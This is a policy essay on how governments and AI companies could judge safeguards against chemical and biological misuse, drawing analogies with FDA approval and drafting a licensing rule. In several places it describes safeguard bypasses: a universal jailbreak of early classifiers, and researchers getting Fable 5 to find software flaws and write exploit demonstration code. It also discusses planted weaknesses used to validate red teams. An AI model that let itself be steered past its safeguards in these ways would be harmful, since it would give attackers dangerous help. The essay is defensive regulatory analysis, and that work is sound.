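The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with chemical and biological weapons. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a company can show that it complies. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

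A signatory must set and justify clear, measurable thresholds for each risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It must then base its decision to release a model on whether the risks are acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the company chooses how much risk to accept but must do so beforehand, so it can't relax its limit when a finished model exceeds it.

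Drug companies fix a trial's endpoint in advance for the same reason. But every drug company faces roughly the same threshold for significance, whereas two AI developers with identical evidence could reach opposite decisions and both comply with the code. The risk tiers are also defined by what a model can do, so they establish when a developer needs safeguards more clearly than how good those safeguards must be. The code calls for mitigations robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, but doesn't specify a success rate or a number of hours.

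The code also commits companies to a "state-of-the-art" framework, defined in the text METR (2025) quotes as one that goes beyond best practice. That standard will rise as the field improves, but it doesn't help if the whole field's methods are weak.

According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The second requirement is good because it makes the developer commit itself before the evidence comes in, which SIGA did not do before the mpox trials. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

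The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. The AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties. The Commission's powers include fining a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and ordering a model's withdrawal. A European regulator can therefore reject a developer's argument, though probably only after release.

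### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days.

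A developer could comply with all of this and still release a model with poor safeguards, as long as it described them honestly. The law affects the quality of safeguards only indirectly, by letting the state attorney general seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework. This makes voluntary promises in the framework enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and keeps its older safety policy separate, so breaking a promise in the older policy would not necessarily break the law.

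New York came closer to setting a standard. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers.

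"Unreasonable risk" would have been as vague as the FDA's "reasonably likely". But a court or a regulator would have had to interpret it, and over several cases developers would have learned roughly what evidence was enough.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

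The industry-wide recommendations set the stricter standard. For models that can help people who have basic training make known weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This argument should include a strong case that jailbreakers could not reliably get around the safeguards for long. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

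Anthropic does commit to making its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This is easier to check, since the company has published red-team results for the first ones. The FDA accepted the same kind of evidence, a comparison with an earlier product, for the newer anthrax vaccine. But the baseline stays the same as models become more useful to attackers, and participants in a public challenge eventually found a universal jailbreak for an early version of the classifiers.

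GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. By contrast, the FDA's rules bind every manufacturer, so no company can argue that it needs a lower standard to keep up with the rest.

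The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with what it calls High capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

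Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Google DeepMind must prepare a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, and it can release the model generally only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. This is the policy most like an approval process, but the applicant and the reviewer work for the same company, and outsiders cannot learn how weak a case would have to be for the body to reject it.

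### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated the model underlying Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

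The company's experts wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Outsiders contributed much of the evidence. Deloitte ran a red team, and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, graded a sequence-design task it had already given to 57 people. On the virology test VCT, Mythos 5 scored 56 percent, far above the average for human experts.

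The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with the model to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in the field, and two of the teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

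Anthropic thought this suggested that access to the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. Results from six teams are weak evidence for that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five, but they could also do so fairly often if specialists kept a modest advantage. No teams worked without AI, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

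Against this, Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. The model sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway. The company also acknowledged that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it did not know whether they would work.

Anthropic handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. At CB-1 it applied the protections without being sure that the model needed them, as it had with Opus 4. At CB-2 it also had serious doubts but decided that the model did not reach the threshold. Anthropic added filters on advanced biology to Fable 5 anyway, so the decision mattered more for security against theft. For models past CB-2, Anthropic's policy recommends security strong enough to resist most operations by leading states, and the company thought that a determined state would have a significant chance of gaining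 access to Mythos 5's unprotected capabilities.

On May 26, two weeks before it released the model, Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold to match the threat better, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The new definition may well be an improvement, but a company with a nearly finished model is badly placed to redefine the threshold that model has to stay under. Reporting the result under both definitions would have been more convincing.

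*Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines the same judgment for the next model, Mythos 5.1. Its reviewers agree that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they object that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. They also object that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risk, although it had given third parties a version of the model to assess other risks. On one design task, they estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the test may have understated the model's ability.

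### The June withdrawal

On June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic released the two models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in a leaked draft, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reads that clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but notes that the order also creates a government benchmark for dangerous capability, which a mandatory system would need. That benchmark covers cybersecurity, so it would not test for help with biological weapons.

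Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, calls the order the first known US use of export controls of its kind.

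The letter did not explain the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

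Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight the company tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. By the company's account, the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the filter blocks as a precaution. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

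If the account is accurate, the report was weak grounds for a withdrawal, because a bypass that gives attackers only what they can get elsewhere adds almost no risk. But the comparison with weaker models covers only the flaws described in the report. It doesn't show what the same technique would have made Fable 5 produce on a harder target, where the weaker models would have failed. The government may have been worried about that or had other evidence, but it has not published its reasoning, so outsiders have only the developer's version.

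The evidence for restoring the models is also hard to interpret. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. This was a good response if officials were worried about that one technique, but it should not have reassured them much if they doubted the safeguards in general. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment included the old safeguards, it is unclear why the models had to be taken down.

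On June 26 the government let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on security standards. These reasons concern the company's cooperation more than its safeguards. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### Licensing without a published standard

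OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's letter. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for wide release. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

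Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. He had given his reasons earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a developer who has seen what happened to Anthropic can't safely treat a government request as optional. Officials in effect decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner works for a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes the administration, though he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

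"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the government's power over releases, but as a way of judging evidence, the system lacks most of what makes a license useful. The FDA publishes its criteria and its reviewers' reasoning, and it can withdraw an Animal Rule approval only after a hearing. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, called the new arrangement "opaque, almost vibes-based". A developer preparing a release in late 2026 can't tell from public documents how many hours of red-teaming would satisfy the government, or whether one narrow bypass would undo the result.

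Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases. After the episode it proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. If evaluators simply added the scores, a trivial jailbreak that everybody knew about could outrank a serious one that only a few people could use. A low score on the first criterion should therefore limit the total.

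### Proposals for outside checks

Anthropic concedes in its policy that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. A second review can change the findings, as when FDA reviewers found more cases of severe allergic reaction to obiltoxaximab than its manufacturer had counted.

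STREAM, a reporting standard that Righetti and others proposed in August 2025, would make such a reading easier. It covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer would report what each test measures and why it matters to the threat, which version of the model it tested, how hard it tried to get the best performance, how people scored on the same questions, and what results would have changed its conclusion. The last item would have been particularly useful for Mythos 5. Anthropic set benchmark scores for its automated tests but weighed them informally against the red teams' opinions, so a reader can't tell what combination of results would have put the model over CB-2.

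A report can meet reporting standards and still be false. In January 2026, the auditing nonprofit AVERI proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how thoroughly an outsider has checked a company's claims. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and limited access to private information. At the fourth, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. AVERI suggests the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

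For safeguards, an auditor could confirm that the tested filters match the deployed ones and inspect the developer's record of fixing bypasses. A high assurance level would mean only that the developer's description was reliable, so a thoroughly audited safeguard could still be weak. An auditor would need a standard to judge whether the safeguard was good enough, and the one GovAI proposed in June partly meets that need. A bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

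## Writing a surrogate-evidence rule for AI safeguards

No regulator has published a standard for judging AI safeguards on surrogate evidence, so the Animal Rule is a good place to start. The draft below combines that rule's criteria with existing proposals for AI. The parts marked "new" are analogies with medicine that go beyond those proposals.

| Clause | What the developer must do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
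| Eligibility | Use stand-in evidence only for claims that nobody can test directly | Animal Rule |
| Mechanism | Explain how the attack works and how the safeguards interrupt it, then test a prediction based on that explanation | Animal Rule; the prediction is new |
| Agreement | Show that two independent kinds of test agree, or validate one kind | Animal Rule; its use for safeguards is new |
| Endpoint | Measure progress toward the harm in the threat model | Animal Rule; Clymer and colleagues |
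| Configuration | Test a system no stronger than the released one, for each way of releasing it | Clymer and colleagues; GovAI |
| Margin | Show that even a pessimistic estimate of added risk is below a limit the regulator set beforehand | Clymer and colleagues; the regulator's role and the pessimistic estimate are new |
| Monitoring | Keep testing after release and report bypasses | Animal Rule; Clymer and colleagues |
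| Disclosure | Publish the evidence and its limits | Animal Rule; the STREAM reporting standard |
| Restricted access | Limit the model to vetted users if the evidence does not support public release | Animal Rule; proposals for managed access |
| Expiry | Reapply after six months or a major change | New; Europe's yearly drug reviews are the closest precedent |
| Withdrawal | Restrict or suspend the model when events named in the license occur | Animal Rule; Clymer and colleagues |

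### Eligibility, mechanism and agreement

The eligibility clause would require developers to directly test everything they can, including block rates and response times. Developers would have to separate their main claim from the testable claims it depends on, and they could not use indirect evidence to make up for failing a direct test. A critic could object that the clause excludes nobody, since every developer's main claim is about a catastrophe, but these requirements would still apply. Eligibility should also end when direct evidence becomes obtainable, as it did for mpox drugs once human trials proved feasible.

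To meet the mechanism clause, a developer would have to explain which steps of the attack need the model's help and how the safeguards slow or stop them. It would not have to explain fully why a neural network refuses one request and answers another, which nobody can do. The greater danger is that somebody makes up a plausible explanation after seeing the results. The enzyme explanation for pyridostigmine's poor results in rats was more than that, because it led to a prediction that could have failed. A developer that credits account bans with most of the delay should likewise predict how much faster testers would work without them, then test the prediction by switching the bans off.

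The agreement clause takes the place of the second species in the FDA's rule. Two tests that look different, such as a red-team campaign and a fixed set of questions, may miss the same weakness if the same specialists wrote the requests for both. Suppose each test has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious weakness. If the misses are independent, both tests miss it 4 percent of the time. If half of each test's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss it about 11 percent of the time.

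Independent tests are hard to find in a small field where the same few groups write the questions, supply the testers and advise the developers. Reviewers could count tests with shared authors as one. A better second test might be an uplift trial in which novices attempt a harmless task with the protected model, after the developer has extended its safeguards to cover that task. The trial would measure what people achieve, whereas a red team measures what the model reveals, so the two should give wrong results for different reasons.

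Outsiders can't run either test well without cooperation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information, and that Europe's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The license should therefore specify what access evaluators get. The FDA also encourages companies to agree with it on study designs and data checks before they begin. McDermott stresses that good study design and reliable data cannot substitute for each other.

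### Test problems with known answers

A developer with only one kind of test could qualify by having an outside body validate it. That body would make several copies of the protected system, plant a known weakness in some, and give them all to the red team without revealing which ones had the weakness. AI safety researchers have suggested similar exercises for other properties that are hard to measure, such as planting hidden behavior in a model to see whether a detection tool finds it.

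The exercise would measure how often the team succeeds against an unsafe system, a figure Kaur had to assume when comparing a skilled campaign with thousands of prompts. If the team finds a share *d* of the planted weaknesses and then finds nothing in the real system, the odds that a similar weakness exists there are multiplied by 1 − *d*. The team can't raise a false alarm, because it has to demonstrate any weakness it reports.

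Suppose the team finds 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, a detection rate of 90 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 68 to 99 percent). A reviewer who initially put the chance of a weakness at 50 percent would lower it to about 9 percent after a clean result, or to 24 percent if the detection rate were 68 percent.

Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones. In one collection of AI models with planted triggers, simple search methods did well because most of the triggers were simple. The outside body could also reuse weaknesses that attackers found in earlier safeguards, provided the testers had not read about them. Neither kind of test can include a type of weakness that nobody has thought of. Validation also applies only to the kind of safeguard tested, since a team that reliably finds holes in filters may be bad at getting past identity checks. Similarly, a company that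 uses one of the FDA's qualified animal models must still show that the model is suitable for its own drug.

### Endpoint, configuration and margin

The endpoint should be the extra time a tester needs to get a complete set of the answers an attack requires, not a block rate. The main objection is that any such set reflects only the attacks specialists have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

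A drug regulator can limit the damage from this problem by approving a drug for one threat, as the FDA did with pyridostigmine and soman. An AI regulator can't, because a released model is available for every kind of attack, including those the application left out. To reduce the problem, though not solve it, the regulator should require the developer to pay a second group of specialists, who have not seen its list, to look for other routes to harm. If they find a serious one, the application should fail until the developer has tested the safeguard against it.

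The configuration clause is hard to apply to safeguards that change often. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its filters every 24 hours, so the system testers attacked on Monday has changed by Tuesday. The license could allow routine updates if the developer reran a fixed set of tests after each one and the results got no worse. A new model, a missing layer of protection or a newly exempt group of customers would need new evidence.

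Small differences between the tested and released systems can matter too. In the same example, the tested system also updates after every three answers a tester obtains, which makes it stronger than the released one against anyone who works quickly. Clymer and colleagues defend this by assuming that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. A reviewer should want evidence for that assumption, since a real attacker might collect 30 answers in an afternoon.

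The margin clause would replace each company's own idea of acceptable risk with a common limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows why a common limit is desirable. It gave OpenAI's framework a score of 25 percent for proof that its safeguards would be sufficient, because the framework leaves that judgment for an internal group to make later.

A numerical limit may seem more precise than the evidence allows. Experts consulted by FAS (2026), an American science policy organization, said that gaps in biological data and evaluations make it hard to set credible baselines or design protections that stay valid as models improve. But a regulator that approves a model accepts some level of risk even if it doesn't write down a limit, and writing one down at least lets people object to that level.

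The regulator could also express its limit as an amount of uplift measured in a repeat of the Active Site trial, using the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected to convert uplift into risk. The conversion is only an opinion, but the regulator could fix it in advance and apply it to every applicant.

### Conditions after approval

Companies often neglect duties that fall due after approval. Of the 85 follow-up studies attached to drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had completed 26 within five years, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Developers would probably neglect the monitoring clause too if it stood alone. But if the license expired after six months, a developer that had not kept testing would have nothing to submit for renewal.

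Disclosure can help attackers, a risk that drug labels don't have. The developer could give the regulator everything and publish a version without the details of successful attacks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who consulted 23 experts to write the STREAM standard, have already worked out much of what a public report on capability tests should contain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with that standard and found that each included useful details the others had left out, so each company could presumably have disclosed more without great difficulty. Like the notice on an Animal Rule drug, the report should also state plainly that nobody has tested the safeguards against a real attack.

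Restricted access burdens honest researchers, especially those at small institutions. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), written for specialized tools, not general models, recommends checking that users are legitimate at each level of risk. It also recommends that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access this way. The burden is easier to justify if the realistic alternative is not releasing the model at all.

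Frequent renewal would favor large companies. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, argues that large companies can afford lawyers and withstand delays in ways that startups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. The rule would reduce this problem by covering only models that would exceed the limit without safeguards, which few small organizations can train. The objection still applies to developers who publish their models' weights. They could not meet the monitoring and withdrawal clauses, so the rule would in effect forbid them to publish the weights of any model it covered.

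Under a withdrawal clause, a trivial bypass could shut down a service that millions of people use. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable, it reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to SecureBio. The license should name the events that trigger action and match the response to their severity, using criteria like the four that Anthropic and others have proposed for grading jailbreaks. The FDA can wait for a hearing before it withdraws a drug, but after a serious bypass an AI regulator would have to suspend access first and hold the hearing within days.

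### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Attackers plan ways around a safeguard, whereas bacteria can only evolve resistance to an antibiotic. Attackers may even use a published test result to decide where to start. A weak result on one topic should therefore count for more than its share of the average, because attackers will concentrate on that topic.

AI evidence also goes out of date much faster than drug evidence. The FDA could still rely on soman experiments from the 1980s when it approved a tablet in 2024, but SecureBio's refusal results were out of date for three of four models within weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* attributes gaps in the evidence partly to the pace of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

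Unlike laboratory trials such as Active Site's, most AI tests are cheap to repeat, so a regulator can require replication and short licenses that would be unreasonable for a drug.

The greatest difference is what happens when the protection doesn't work. A company seeking approval for an antidote does not release the poison, so if the antidote is useless, victims are roughly where they would have been without it, apart from side effects and the loss of any better treatment the government might have bought instead. An AI developer releases the hazard along with the safeguard, so if the safeguard is useless, the model can give help with an attack to people who would otherwise have had none.

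### Why "reasonably likely" may be too weak

Let *q* be the chance that the protection works. Suppose an antidote saves *B* lives in an attack if it works and costs *C* lives through side effects whether it works or not. The expected gain is *qB* − *C*, which is positive if

*q* > *C*/*B*.

Now suppose releasing a protected model saves *V* lives a year, for example through faster medical research, but costs *H* lives a year if the safeguards fail. The expected gain is *V* − (1 − *q*)*H*, which is positive if

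*q* > 1 − *V*/*H*.

The survey paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a rough value for *H*. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained several capabilities. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year. The other values in this example (*V* = 100, *B* = 1,000 and *C* = 10) are invented.

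| Chance that the protection works | Antidote: net lives saved per attack | Protected model: net lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | −500 |
| 80% | 790 | −140 |
| 95% | 940 | 40 |
| 99% | 980 | 88 |

The antidote is worth approving if it has more than a 1 percent chance of working, while the model is worth releasing only if its safeguards have more than about a 92 percent chance. If "reasonably likely" means something like 80 percent, it is a very cautious standard for the antidote and a reckless one for the model.

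The result depends heavily on *V*. If releasing the model saved 1,000 lives a year, the safeguards would need only a 17 percent chance of working. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the delay could slow progress across the whole economy. This is a serious argument, but much of the benefit may be available without giving everyone access. The calculation overstates the danger of a single release, because the experts were asked about AI in general and attackers may already have other models.

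Suppose that restricting the model to vetted users still saves 60 of the 100 lives and cuts the harm from failed safeguards to 120 expected deaths. Restricted release is then worthwhile if the safeguards have more than a 50 percent chance of working. Public release is better than restricted release only if that chance is above about 96 percent. With these figures, "reasonably likely" is good enough for restricted release but not for public release. This is why the draft requires a pessimistic estimate of public risk to stay below the limit.

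### The case against approval, and for it

Barnett and Thiergart give the best support for the view that surrogate evidence can never justify accepting a catastrophic risk, although they make a partial exception for misuse. Besides their argument about upper bounds, they point out that evaluators look only for dangers they have thought of. A model trained on genetic data as well as text might detect a biological threat that no human evaluator would. They conclude that tests can show the latest point by which somebody must act, but cannot guarantee safety.

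Refusing every application also has downsides, but the calculation above shows when refusal is right. If failed safeguards would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year instead of 1,200, and the benefit stayed at 100 lives, the developer would need 99.9 percent confidence. Expert judgment about attackers can't support that much confidence, so no amount of surrogate evidence should be enough.

Clymer and colleagues represent the view that surrogate evidence can be enough for smaller risks if the developer leaves a safety margin and keeps monitoring. They treat a safety case as a continuing process rather than a one-time certification, and they call their own risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Their approach seems right for a model on a company's own servers, where the company can act on problems it finds.

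Carpenter and Ezell are more careful than those who think approval is the wrong tool for AI altogether. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse. The two parts reinforce each other, because a company will run the tests properly if it can't sell the product otherwise. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, makes a related point in favor of approval. It cites Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

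According to Carpenter and Ezell, this arrangement works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the company, confirm that the tests took place, and measure well-known harms in large samples of people. AI fits these conditions poorly. Developers and customers can modify a model in ways that change its risk, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product. Catastrophic misuse has no well-established warning signs like the blood test results that reveal liver damage. Supervision would also take many people. In 2022, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no similar workforce exists for AI.

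The AI Now Institute (2024) argued that FDA-style review suits particular applications better than the general models they are built on, because nobody can list all the harms a general model might cause. The draft rule avoids part of this problem by licensing one configuration against named routes to harm. It does not address developers who are abroad or who conceal their models.

Carpenter and Ezell do not consider these obstacles permanent. US drug law began in 1906 with no power to keep most drugs off the market. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. An AI regulator could also start by requiring disclosure and add a veto once the tests had improved. But crises helped drive the changes in drug law, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might leave a situation that is hard to escape. *Certified Safe* (2024) favors serious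 consideration of approval for frontier AI but says that significant groundwork has to come first.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes approval because it expects regulators to favor established companies and punish politically unpopular ones. But it considers the White House's informal vetting worse in some ways, because a formal agency would have to give technical reasons and allow appeals. Senators may be moving toward such a system. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block certain models, though companies could challenge those blocks in federal court. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed over who should run the tests.

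Approval seems defensible for the narrow claim that a few large developers' safeguards prevent catastrophic misuse. It would be much harder to justify as a general license to sell AI, because most of the harms that license would cover are smaller and regulators can observe them directly.

### A hypothetical application

Suppose a company wants to offer a model to the public through its own website and a cloud platform. Without safeguards, the model could help people with basic laboratory training make a known biological weapon. The regulator's limit is 0.03 additional successful attacks a year. All the figures are invented.

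| Clause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Direct tests of the filters and response times, with stand-ins only for the claim about attacks | Pass |
| Mechanism | The company predicted that testers would work twice as fast without account bans; they worked 1.8 times as fast | Pass |
| Agreement | The red team and the question set used the same authors, but the team found 18 of 20 planted weaknesses | Pass, for the filters only |
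| Endpoint | Extra time needed for a complete set of answers; a second group of specialists found no other serious route | Pass |
| Configuration | The company tested its website but not the cloud platform, where customers can turn off monitoring | Fail for the platform |
| Margin | Best estimate of 0.022 added attacks a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.006 to 0.07 | Fail for public release |
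| Monitoring | In ten drills, staff fixed nine bypasses within two weeks but took 41 days over the tenth; the limit was 30 | Fail until repeated |
| Disclosure | A full report for the regulator and a public version that states the limits of the evidence | Pass |

The regulator should refuse public release. The best estimate is below the limit, but the pessimistic estimate is more than twice the limit, and the cloud platform has weaker protection that nobody has tested.

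The company then asks to offer the model only to vetted researchers through its website. A separate team tries 60 times to pose as a vetted researcher and succeeds three times. That is a 5 percent success rate, and the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 14 percent. If 14 percent of attackers gained access, the pessimistic estimate would fall from 0.07 to about 0.01 added attacks a year, well below the limit.

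But attackers can apply more than once. If each attempt had an independent 14 percent chance of success, about 36 percent of attackers would get in within three attempts, and the estimate would be 0.025. With a fourth attempt, it would exceed 0.03. The regulator could therefore grant a six-month license for vetted researchers on the condition that the company reject anyone who has failed three times. This works only if the company can recognize returning applicants, so the identity team would have to test that ability too. The calculation also leaves out attackers who are vetted researchers, which is one reason to keep monitoring the accounts.

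The license would begin once the company had passed new response drills. The license would list the events that suspend access, such as a universal jailbreak that the company can't fix within 30 days, or an impostor rate above the one in the application. Any extension to the cloud platform would need its own tests.

More red-teaming would probably not lead to approval for public release, because most of the range from 0.006 to 0.07 comes from judgments about how many attackers there are and how long they keep trying. Unless those judgments change, the company would have to cut the remaining added risk by more than half to bring the pessimistic estimate below 0.03.
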